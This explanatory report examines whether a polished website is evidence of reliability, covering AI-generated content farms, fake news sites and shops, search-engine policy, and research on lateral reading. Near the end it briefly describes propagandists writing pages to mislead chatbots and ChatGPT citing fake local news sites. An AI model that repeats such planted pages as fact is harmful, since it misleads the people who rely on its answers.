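The most important missing number is the current likelihood ratio of polish. A suitable method has existed since at least 2002, when Fallis and Frické tested other features of web pages in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*. They compared 100 pages about treating fever in children with authoritative medical sources, classed each page as more or less accurate, and calculated likelihood ratios for features that published guidelines recommended looking for.

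Accurate sites were more likely to display the logo of HONcode (a quality seal for health sites), use a .org domain and carry a copyright notice. Named authors and medical credentials were not associated with accuracy, and advertising was not associated with inaccuracy. In *Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome*, Frické, Fallis and colleagues later ran a similar test on 116 websites about this hand and wrist condition, with orthopaedic surgeons judging the accuracy.

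The copyright notice was informative on those pages in 2002 even though anyone can type one, presumably because careful publishers were more likely to include it. An easily copied feature can be informative until careless publishers start using it too, so an old likelihood ratio may be badly out of date.

To measure the ratio for polish, researchers could have one group rate the look of each page with its text made unreadable, while specialists check the text without seeing the design. They would need to include sites that readers come across. They would also need to repeat the test for different subjects, since polish may be stronger evidence on a shop's page than on a health page, and over time, as the tools for building sites improve.

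Nobody knows what share of the unfamiliar sites people visit is reliable, which a reader would need to know to set the prior odds. We also don't know whether readers have started to give polish less weight, or whether a poor look is still a bad sign.

Even without these numbers, we can tell that polish alone can't justify much confidence. A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 3 that a site is reliable and wants to be 90% sure needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27. If 90% of reliable sites look polished, polish is strong enough evidence only if at most about 3% of unreliable sites look polished too. With AI builders available for $25 a month, the real share is almost certainly much higher.

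## AI-generated sites that have passed as real publishers and shops

How far readers can trust a polished look depends partly on how many of the sites they visit are AI-made and unchecked. Researchers now have reasonable estimates of how much web text AI writes, but they know much less about how many people read it or how much of it is false.

### How much of the web AI writes

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 35% of new websites by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted, which is the best-known figure. They sampled pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, for each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram v3, a commercial detector of AI text, skipping pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.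 In their own tests, Pangram correctly classified every text longer than 50 words.

The 35% therefore depends on a single paragraph from each page, and it includes text that a person wrote with some help from AI.

Other teams have counted different things. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for sites where most of the prose is AI-generated, judging each site by 15 of its pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of all pages, old and new, that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, made a similar estimate for the Pew Research Center, but only for pages in English. Search Engine Journal reports that Graphite, a firm that helps websites rank in search results, has made an estimate for new articles.

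| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New sites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text, early 2025 | About 35% |
| He and Govindan | New sites with mostly AI-generated prose, early 2025 | 25.0% |
| He and Govindan | The same, early 2026 | 20.9% |
| Graphite, in Search Engine Journal | New English articles that are mainly AI-generated, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 | About 24% |
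| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages with significant signs of AI authorship, July 2026 | 10% |

The two estimates for early 2025 are compatible, because a site whose owner used AI to tidy up a few paragraphs could count towards the 35% but not the 25%. The apparent fall to 20.9% a year later is probably a measurement error, because He and Govindan used a free detector that performs poorly on recent models. When they made 67 new sites with Wix's overhauled AI builder in September 2026, their system didn't recognise any of them as AI-generated. Pangram's commercial detector recognised them all, but using it on the whole sample would have cost over 300 times as much.

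The gap between 24% and 10% is more surprising, since both teams took their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used an open version of Pangram's detector. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and adjusted their estimate for the AI text that detectors miss and the human text they wrongly flag. Those adjustments may explain much of the gap. Pew may also have used a stricter standard by counting only "significant" signs of AI. When Bestvater and colleagues left out pages older than ChatGPT, their figure rose to over a third.

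AI text is more common on some kinds of site than others. In Pew's samples from early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure represents about five of 669 pages, and the detector had flagged 0.4% of .gov pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites.

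Many of these publishers are probably well-meaning and use AI to describe real services. He and Govindan found that businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics often used AI text on sites with little more than contact details and a booking form.

### Has the web become less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether false claims became more common as AI text spread. They had an AI model pick out up to five checkable claims from each page, then asked 50 people to search for evidence for or against them. They compared each month's share of contradicted claims with its share of AI text. The correlation was −0.19, which isn't statistically significant and, if anything, suggests fewer false claims as AI text increased. Most American adults in their survey thought they were seeing more false information as AI content spread.

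The test was too small to detect a moderate rise in errors. Each person checked claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages and 1,250 claims, or about 38 claims a month. As an invented example, if 10% of claims on human-written pages and 15% on AI-written ones were false, a rise in AI text from nothing to 35% would increase the overall error rate from 10% to only 11.75%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by about five percentage points, more than enough to hide that increase.

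People also checked the claims fairly quickly, taking 41 minutes on average, or less than two minutes per claim if every page had five claims. The researchers counted a claim as an error only if reliable evidence contradicted it. A made-up remark by a made-up expert often leaves no evidence either way, so a checker might reasonably have chosen "not enough evidence".

The result is still a good reason not to equate "AI-made" with "false". But it is weak evidence that AI-written pages are as accurate as human-written ones, because the researchers compared months that had more AI text with months that had less, not the two kinds of page.

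### Counting AI news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a list of what it calls AI content farms. NewsGuard (2026) defines these as sites that churn out AI-generated, often inaccurate news and information to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. It reports that it had found 3,006 of them, in 16 languages, by March 2026.

According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, Pangram's software flags sites where AI wrote a significant part of the content, and analysts then remove the false alarms. The total had more than doubled in a year to 3,006 sites and was growing by 300 to 500 a month, so it is probably well above that now.

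NewsGuard's first count, in April 2023, found only 49 sites. But *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, explains that NewsGuard's analysts found those sites by searching for phrases that chatbots often produce. Some of the increase since then must come from better detection.

A much larger count comes from France. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports on an investigator who has identified more than 15,000 French-language news sites made with generative AI, five times as many as NewsGuard listed in 16 languages. The investigator probably both searched more thoroughly than NewsGuard and used different standards. Jordaan describes only how the sites were made, while NewsGuard also describes their accuracy and purpose.

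Neither count shows what share of AI news sites are unreliable, because NewsGuard specifically looks for bad sites. The counts also give an abandoned blog the same weight as a site with millions of readers.

### Brown Brothers Media

The health experts in the Stanford research relied heavily on a site's reputation, but a publisher can buy a site that already has one. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology magazine *Futurism*, describes how Brown Brothers Media bought established online publications and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month across its network.

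One of these publications was *Space Daily*, which had covered space for over three decades. In *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, Tangermann (2026) looked into two of the site's writers. The site presented "Dr. Katherine Chen" as a former systems engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with 15 years' experience of deep space missions, and "Dr. James Whitfield" as an aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency (ESA). Neither exists. ESA said it had no record of Whitfield working there. NASA declined to comment, but its website doesn't mention a Katherine Chen.

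The company used a known name and a long history, then added expert credentials. The reporters discovered this by checking these identity cues, but ordinary readers had little reason to check an author's biography on a site they may have known for years. Someone who did look up *Space Daily* would have found a real publication with a long record, though that record was no longer relevant.

The company admitted that before May 2026 it had used bylines that "did not identify real people" and some fake credentials, and said, "That was wrong." It said it had since stopped using those bylines and begun to correct or remove older articles. Tangermann reports that the company deleted vast numbers of articles once *Futurism* started asking questions, and that *Space Daily* was still publishing nonsense in late September. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports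 that the whole network had stopped publishing by the end of that month, at least temporarily.

Maggie Ortlieb founded *VegOut*, one of these titles, and ran it for about ten years before selling it. She complained that the new owners had made it "just another AI-written content website", according to AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*.

Brown Brothers seems to have been mainly a bulk publisher, but it also lied about who its authors were. AI made it cheaper to exploit the titles the company had bought, but the method didn't require AI. AV Club notes that the company relied on cheap writers in Southeast Asia before AI was good enough to replace them, and anyone can invent an engineer as an author without a language model.

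One cheaper way to give a site a history is to reuse an old domain. The researchers He and Govindan found 2,470 mostly AI-generated sites in Bing's search results, and about two-thirds had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Roughly a third of those older domains had seemed unused or had become inactive before AI text appeared on them. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997, but later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Its ".org" address and age could mislead readers who take either as a good sign.

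Other sites stayed in operation but switched to AI text. Of those on WordPress, 20.1% also changed their visual theme, compared with 14.0% of sites that were not mostly AI-generated. A new theme can make a site look better maintained at the same time as its owner stops writing the content.

### Invented experts and reporters

In two months, a site called News-USA Today quoted Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Richman (2026) pointed out on EFF's blog, in *'News' Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*, that none of them exist.

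The site's name resembles the national newspaper *USA Today*'s, and quotations attributed to a well-known organisation make an article look as though a reporter had interviewed people there. EFF could tell the quotations were false because it knows who works there. A reader could have found out almost as easily, since EFF lists its staff online, but few people look up every expert in a news story.

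Richman calls the names hallucinations, meaning that an AI model probably made them up while writing the articles. If so, the publisher may not have planned to invent anyone. But a human editor who checked even one of the quotations would have found the problem, so five fake experts in two months strongly suggest that nobody was checking.

In April 2026, an email to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, exposed a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email was from a reporter named "Michael Chen". According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), it came from a generic address, contained the title of an article that supposedly hadn't been written, and offered only a written interview with loaded questions.

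Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston used an AI detector and concluded that the email, the reporter and nearly all the site's articles were machine-generated. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the site had published 94 articles since late December through an automated process. This case is harder to classify than News-USA Today because a real person's answers could be accurate even if the reporter was not real.

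Eighteen sites that He and Govindan found, on subjects such as recipes and home life, sent their advertising income to the same account. Each site credited all its articles to one fictitious author, who had an AI-generated portrait and a vague biography. Together, the sites had published more than 290,000 posts.

Three of the invented people in these cases have the surname Chen. Language models may tend to reuse the same few names, but Chen is one of the most common surnames in the world, so a reader who treated it as a warning sign would mostly suspect real people.

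### Fake shops and copied pages

Fraudsters use AI-built sites to steal money or passwords directly. The largest count of such sites comes from the cybersecurity firm Netcraft, and accounts of it differ. *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) describes 100,000 AI-generated websites that impersonated almost 200 brands. Thales' *Cyber attackers are using AI tools to build realistic fake websites* reports nearly 100,000 domains, 194 brands and 68 countries, and says criminals created the domains with the help of illicit AI tools.

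The second description is weaker. A domain is only a web address, and AI may have contributed very little to a page that somebody made with an AI tool. The 100,000 figure is therefore best read as a measure of how much fraudsters use such tools.

Netcraft's *Sophisticated AI-generated Gitbook lures phishing the crypto industry* describes a year spent tracking someone who used AI to help create more than 17,000 sites aimed at customers of over 30 cryptocurrency brands. A lure site led victims to a phishing page that captured their details, sometimes including the one-time codes meant to protect their accounts.

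The number of sites is a poor guide to the number of criminals if a single operation can produce 17,000 of them. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a smaller network whose operators accidentally left their AI prompts in the sites' code. Axios says such networks usually exist either to steal visitors' data and payments or to collect money from advertisers who don't realise where their ads will appear. These advertisers may lose money even if no reader believes the sites' content.

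AI helps fraudsters mainly by improving their text and by making smaller targets worthwhile. In 2024, Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* explained that a language model can give a scam site a professional tone and correct grammar, citing "Cleveland Invest", a fictional organisation whose site listed its "six key strengths". Thales says that criminals used to imitate only the most popular sites, such as PayPal and Netflix, because each fake took effort. Now they also copy small businesses, including shops that have recently closed, and advertise discounted stock that they never deliver.

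McCarty Carino herself came across what was probably a fake shop while half-watching television and searching Google on her phone for Davines, an Italian brand of hair products. Knowing the brand didn't protect her, because a copy takes its credibility from the original.

Fraudsters also clone news pages to promote investments. They copy a well-known outlet's logo and layout, then add an invented article in which a celebrity or politician explains how they got rich. The article links to a trading site that takes deposits. The fake bank in the 2006 phishing experiment also relied on a copied design. Fraudsters can copy a page without AI, but AI can quickly write a new article for each country.

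None of these counts measures losses, since a fake shop might take thousands of orders or disappear before anyone visits it. To measure the money lost to AI-built sites, investigators would have to match victims' reports to particular sites, establish that AI built them, and estimate how many victims would have fallen for an older kind of fake anyway. Without that work, a rising count of fake sites is good evidence that they have become cheaper to make, but weaker evidence that more people are falling for them.

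### How many people see these sites?

The harm may be smaller than one would expect from the counts. Stanford researchers found that the fake local news sites they studied drew few visitors, and most AI content farms probably draw few too. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the two least-connected groups of sites account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since late 2021. Some of the AI-written sites that He and Govindan looked at were hobby projects or seemed abandoned. Participants in the Yale and Tow Center research who liked such sites had visited them because a researcher sent them there.

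But an average doesn't describe the largest sites. Brown Brothers claimed in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month, and Tangermann reports an estimate of ten million for *Space Daily* alone. AV Club, summarising the investigation, says the network had more monthly page views than NPR, the American public radio organisation, and nearly as many as *The Washington Post*. The 50 million is the company's own figure, and it counts page views rather than people, so someone who opens five articles without reading any counts five times. Even if the true figure were half as large, the network would still be far from obscure.

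Most of this traffic seems to have come from Google. Dupré and Christian found Brown Brothers' articles at the top of the "For You" page in Google News, which suggests stories to readers who haven't searched for anything. An automated system recommended *Space Daily* to these readers, and its familiar title and tidy page gave them no reason to question it.

Search engines can also bring a site a large audience through many pages that each get few visits. If each of the 290,000 posts on the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites drew one visit a week, the owner would have more than a million visits a month. He and Govindan think that mostly AI-generated sites tend to make money this way. Only 3.1% of them had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, which suggests that their owners don't depend on readers coming back, something many of the Tow Center participants were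 reluctant to do.

A site may not need visitors if a chatbot repeats its claims. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes a group of sites that posed as local news before the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 answers, about half the total. The Bot Mutiny article also describes the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, one of the sites, which claimed to cover Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan but had only 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

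NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and it isn't clear how much of their text AI wrote. The sites also may not have changed anyone's vote. But someone who reads only the chatbot's answer never sees the *Beacon*'s homepage, where the 16 stories about one man might have made them suspicious.

### What site builders and search engines have done

In May 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two phishing pages that criminals had made with a popular AI site builder. The builder did not require users to verify an email address or phone number before publishing a site. Two examples are too few to show how common such pages are, and verification would only slow down a determined fraudster, who can easily get a new email address.

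Whether a fake site is removed often depends on the company it imitates. Thales notes that the owners of very large sites had the resources to find copies and have them taken down. A small shop may not know it has been copied until an angry customer calls, and a shop that has closed may have nobody left to report the fake.

Google's spam policy prohibits publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers, whether a person or a machine writes them. This is a sensible way to distinguish a plumber's site from a content farm, but Google has to judge the publisher's purpose to apply it. Google continues to update its systems, most recently with a spam update in August 2026, and its head of search engineering says the spam team is still well-resourced, according to *Google Confirms Its Search Spam Team Is Fighting Spam* (Schwartz, 2026).

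The results have been mixed. Brown Brothers reached the top of Google News while this policy was in force. When *Futurism* approached Google before publishing its investigation, the company gave only a general comment and didn't seem to take any lasting action. Dupré and Christian say this appeared to change after publication. But Huo found that Google's products didn't promote the fake local news sites that ChatGPT was citing, so it is possible to filter out at least some of them.

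The best measurements are for Bing. He and Govindan searched it for 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025, and 43.8% of the searches returned at least one mostly AI-generated site in the top ten results. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, so Bing barely demoted them, and a high rank is no sign that a person wrote the page. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a search engine should demote pages for being unhelpful or wrong, and the researchers didn't measure either.

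Google has also extended its spam policies to attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why such manipulation is hard to stop at the source.

*Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that since 30 August 2026 Google has not applied certain manual demotions to search results in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, because it is trying to settle a case under EU competition rules. *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (Montti, 2026) explains that the change concerns "site reputation abuse", in which an established site carries other companies' pages to help them rank. The change is therefore not an amnesty for AI spam. Google now has a system that can rank those parts of a site separately. It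 isn't clear that the old penalty would have applied to Brown Brothers, since it owned the sites whose reputations it was using.

Cutting off content farms' advertising revenue might work better than demoting their pages one by one. NewsGuard offers its list to advertisers, as well as to readers and platforms, so that advertisers can avoid buying space on these sites. Google could also do more. He and Govindan found its advertising service, AdSense, on 16.9% of mostly AI-generated sites, compared with 12.1% of other sites, so Google may be helping to fund some of the content farms it tries to keep out of its search results.

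## How to check a polished website

Search engines filter out only some unreliable sites, so readers have to judge many of the others themselves. Looking harder at the page rarely helps, because an AI tool can supply almost everything on it. It is better to find out what other people have published about the site and its claims, roughly in this order:

1. Decide what is at stake.
2. Leave the page and search for its publisher.
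3. Confirm on their own websites that the people and organisations it names exist.
4. Look at the domain's registration and at archived versions of the site.
5. Trace the one claim that matters to its original source.
6. Rely on the claim, set it aside or keep looking.

Most of these steps check who is behind the site. Only tracing the claim checks whether the content is right, so a reader who can quickly find the same fact in a better source can skip the other steps.

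### What each step can show

How long to spend checking a site depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong film review might waste an evening. If an unfamiliar health page tells someone who has just started a blood-pressure drug that they can safely eat grapefruit, ten minutes of checking is worthwhile, because grapefruit can raise the level of some of these drugs in the blood and a mistake could harm them.

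Lateral reading means leaving a page early to find out what other sources say about it. It can reveal who pays for a site and what the publisher is known for, but a badly worded search may return only the publisher's own account. In *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a historian checking minimumwage.com typed "minimum wage.com" into Google and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Quotation marks around the site's name and an extra word such as "funding" would probably have helped. Wikipedia is a reasonable place to start, mainly for the sources it links to. In *Fact Checking 101*, Wineburg (2025) calls it a mistake to assume that Wikipedia is always unreliable.

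If the page names a doctor, the reader can look for them on their hospital's website or in a public register of doctors, without using the page's own links. This can expose invented experts, like the five supposed Electronic Frontier Foundation "staffers" who had never worked there. Finding a real doctor can't show that they wrote the page or even know about it. Research Gold, for example, used real people's names and photos without permission. If the answer matters a lot, the reader can contact the doctor through their employer.

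ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, runs a free lookup that shows when a web address was registered, but often not who owns it, because many owners keep their details private. The Wayback Machine may show what the site looked like in earlier years. Both are most useful for catching contradictions, such as a clinic "serving patients online since 1998" at an address registered last spring. A site's age alone is weak evidence, because an honest clinic may be new and an old site may have changed owners, as *Space Daily* did when Brown Brothers bought it.

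The reader can trace the claim they would act on to its source. If the page cites a study, they can search for its exact title, then check that the study exists and supports the claim. For the grapefruit claim, the leaflet that comes with the drug is a better source than any study the page cites. Tracing the claim would catch a mistake by the well-meaning physiotherapist, whose clinic would pass every identity check. But a source can be wrong, and one correct claim doesn't make the others on the page correct.

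A reader can rely on a claim once they find support for it in a source they have separate reasons to trust. If the publisher has lied about its identity, the reader can dismiss the site without checking anything else. Otherwise, they can keep looking until another result wouldn't change their decision. Someone who still can't confirm the grapefruit advice after ten minutes should stop searching and ask a pharmacist.

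### How fact-checkers compare with historians and students

The best-known evidence for lateral reading comes from a study in which Wineburg and McGrew asked 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates to think aloud while judging live websites. They told participants they could leave a page whenever they liked.

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants earned two points for an accurate, specific description of a site, one for a vague one and none for a wrong one.

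Every fact-checker scored 2 on the College's site, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians didn't clearly favour either site, and 60% of the students chose the College.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. Two historians and nine students never left it, and the other historians and students left after about a minute and a half. Students praised the page's layout, its lack of adverts and the font of its logo. Seven historians commented on the references and generally took them as a good sign, although the ten references included two Yahoo News blogs and the *Free Dictionary*.

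One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the page, read about the College on Wikipedia and came back after 80 seconds. Now that he knew who had published the article, he recognised its phrase about not singling out any group as an argument against programmes to protect gay students. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

In another task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site belonged to a "nonprofit research organization" that was really created by Berman and Company, a public relations firm lobbying for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, in less than three and a half minutes on average. Six historians and 40% of the students also found the connection, but took about twice as long, and many needed a prompt to look for the site's backers.

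Fact-checkers search for a living, so their success doesn't show that other people would do as well by copying them. The researchers also chose sites with hidden or misleading identities and awarded points for uncovering them. Most importantly, journalists had already written about both organisations, whereas a search for an AI-built site that appeared last week may return only the site itself.

### Can people learn lateral reading?

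Several teams have since taught lateral reading to students, with modest results on average. Wineburg describes a trial that gave 12th-grade government classes in Lincoln, Nebraska, six hours of lessons. According to *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the researchers randomised groups of students rather than individuals, and students who had the lessons improved significantly at judging online content.

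Wineburg writes that the students nearly doubled their ability to find quality information, compared with a control group. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues give the effect as *d* = 0.34, about a third of a standard deviation. This means an average student who had the lessons would do better than about 63% of those who hadn't. Both descriptions could be right if the students' scores started low.

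At Georgia State University, 3,488 students took 150 minutes of online lessons during a government course, and their scores rose by 18%. Wineburg, whose research group developed the lessons, describes a comparison of the same students before and after the course, so some of the gain might come from the rest of the course or from taking a similar test twice.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compared 136 college students who had lessons with 94 who didn't. Students rated how often they found out who publishes a website, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The average rose from 3.01 to 3.53 among the taught students and from 2.76 to 2.97 in the control group. The taught students' average for checking information against another source was already high, at about 3.8, and didn't change. Students may overstate how often they check, given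 how many of the Stanford undergraduates never left the page.

*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, covers 2,278 middle and high school students who took a similar course. The students came to prefer lateral reading and used it more. The strongest evidence comes from only 316 students, whose teachers also taught a control class.

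The broadest summary is *Judging a text by its author*, a meta-analysis by Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025). They combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches they compared. But the results varied so much that they would expect a similar study's effect to fall anywhere between −0.33 and 1.17. If the effects follow a normal distribution, roughly one such programme in seven would have no benefit or make people worse at assessing sources.

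Two large recent trials had weaker results. In one, Martini and colleagues asked 2,288 high school students in northern Italy to use their phones to judge whether Instagram posts were scientifically valid. Some classes first watched a 21-minute video about lateral reading, others watched videos on different approaches, and a control group took the test before seeing any video. None of the videos significantly improved accuracy. The lateral reading video helped indirectly by getting a small number of students to search, and those students were more accurate.

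The other trial, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), covered 2,666 adults representative of the German population. One group learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both got slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the control group, and the differences between them were no longer clear.

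These trials measure the effect of offering a lesson, and their averages include everyone who ignored it. They are good evidence that a short video won't change most people's habits. They are weaker evidence on whether looking up a site helps those who do it, though results from the few Italian students who did so suggest that it does.

### The South Florida Standard

The South Florida Standard looked like a well-staffed local newspaper. Its "about" page listed seven journalists with photographs and biographies, gave a street address in Miami, and promised to verify information and correct errors promptly.

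Kate Payne, a reporter at *The Florida Trib*, had never heard of the site or any of its journalists, although their biographies described long careers in Florida. The site also had no adverts or subscriptions to pay its journalists, according to KCRW's *Question Everything*, a podcast whose producers joined the investigation. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), a republished version of Payne's report, describes what she and the producers did next.

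| Check | What it revealed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the journalists | Almost no history outside the site | Who had invented them |
| Comparing articles with other outlets | Stories apparently copied from Florida Politics and rewritten by AI | Why anyone would do this without adverts |
| Emailing the site | An admission that AI had generated the names | Who was answering the emails |
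| Examining the source code | Two sister sites, and links to a reputation management firm | Whether the firm's clients were involved |
| Looking at archived copies | A sister site dating back to 2023 | How many other sites there were |

The easiest way to expose the site was to search for its journalists' names. Some had social media profiles, but these dated from early 2026 and had no posts or followers. Mediaite's *Florida News Site Shuts Down After Getting Busted for Fake AI Reporters* adds that the same biographies appeared in profiles on several platforms. Someone who counted the profiles without opening them might have taken them as confirmation that the journalists were real.

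Searching for a reporter's name could also mislead by finding a real person who had no career in journalism. At least nine "reporters" on the Standard and its two sister sites had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The site's administrators called any such match a coincidence.

The reporters needed expert help to find the owner. Casey Frechette, a journalism professor with two decades of web development experience, examined the code and was "99% confident" that the same operator managed all three sites. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, which helps clients push unwanted search results out of sight.

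Harrison Dupré reports in *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down* that the administrators at first dismissed any connection with the company's founder, Drew Chapin. Chapin later acknowledged responsibility and called the site a six-month experiment in how search engines rank pages. Archived copies showed that one of the sister sites was much older than that. At times in 2023, every reporter on its homepage shared a name with someone convicted of fraud, and one of the names was Chapin's.

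Chapin said he had set up 17 similar sites, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, or about 13 visitors per page. He wouldn't provide a full list or discuss his clients. The investigation didn't establish that any of the people with convictions had paid for the sites, though the sites may have existed to bury those convictions under harmless articles.

An ordinary reader could have ruled out the site without knowing any of this, by spending a few minutes looking up two or three of its journalists. When a newsroom full of supposedly experienced reporters has no record of earlier work, that is reason enough not to trust it. Chapin showed a reporter how an AI assistant could produce a new site of this kind, complete with staff and articles, in 15 minutes.

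When the reporters began asking questions, the administrators removed the staff biographies and then took the site offline, but the Internet Archive still has copies. Payne (2026), in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, says the Standard's address now redirects visitors to the investigation.

### When searching makes things worse

Before the investigation, a search for the South Florida Standard could have turned up a press release announcing that it had expanded to seven reporters. The release appeared on the websites of the *Manchester Times* and a country music station, and both copies listed the invented editor, Sofia Delgado, as the contact. A hurried reader might have counted a newspaper and a radio station as two independent confirmations, when both pages came from the Standard.

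Searching for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks can reveal copied text. If the same wording appears on several sites, they probably have the same source and should count only once. The search won't find copies reworded with AI, so it also helps to ask how each site could have got its information. An account by a reporter who had visited the Standard's newsroom would be good evidence that the newsroom existed.

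Searching online to evaluate a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it, according to *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that the researchers asked 3,006 people to rate recently published stories. Those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true than those who didn't search. The researchers repeated the experiment four times with consistent results.

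The 19% is a relative increase. As an invented example, if 30 out of 100 people believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching. Aslett and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among people whose search engines gave them low-quality results. Because the stories were recent, reliable outlets may not have had time to correct them, leaving mostly sites repeating the claim.

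Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but Aslett and colleagues found inconsistent evidence of the same effect for true stories from mainstream sources. Searching therefore seems to have made low-quality sources more convincing whether or not their stories were true.

The German trial found no such backfire. Learning to search for claims increased people's trust in trustworthy sources on average, while learning lateral reading reduced their trust in untrustworthy ones. The German participants may have avoided the backfire because they had just learned a search strategy. The trials also measured different things, so the German result doesn't show that people can safely search for any new story.

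This is a reason to investigate the publisher before searching for the story, and not to treat the number of results as evidence. If the story is only a few hours old and every result comes from an unfamiliar site, waiting a day may be more useful than searching again.

### AI assistants as checkers

An AI assistant with web search can do the tedious parts of this procedure. It could look up all seven of the Standard's journalists, or every reference on a health page, in less time than most people would need for one or two. But its answer depends on the pages it finds. Before *The Florida Trib* published its investigation, an assistant could easily have relied on the Standard's "about" page and press release and described it as a real newsroom.

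ChatGPT made this kind of mistake in NPR's test, where about half of its answers cited sites posing as local news. NPR chose a subject that these sites covered, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT cites fake sites in general.

Propagandists also write pages to mislead chatbots. KCRW describes a NewsGuard test of Anthropic's Claude, which NewsGuard had previously found very reliable. The test uncovered new Russian disinformation campaigns of this kind. A person checking one site will rarely come across such pages, but a chatbot that reads many obscure pages might.

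Readers can reduce the risk by asking an assistant for evidence instead of a verdict. For example, they could ask it to find independent sources about a publisher, leave out the publisher's own pages and press releases, and link to each source. They should then open the one or two links the answer depends on. It also helps to ask which people and references the assistant couldn't find, because a summary may not mention them.

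Asking an AI assistant that answers without searching the web is a weaker check. If an AI model wrote the page, the assistant may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, so its agreement is little evidence that the page is right.

### Distrusting sound sites

A reader who learns to look for warning signs may start to see them everywhere. This incredulity error can be as harmful as gullibility if it leads someone to ignore correct advice about a drug. Most of the Stanford undergraduates who preferred the splinter group's website also passed over a better source, the Academy.

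Some media literacy lessons seem to make this worse. One of the videos in the Italian trial taught students to recognise manipulative tactics such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. Martini and colleagues found that it made students more sceptical in general and reduced their trust in scientifically valid posts. The lessons in the German trial didn't have this effect, perhaps because they taught people to look for outside evidence.

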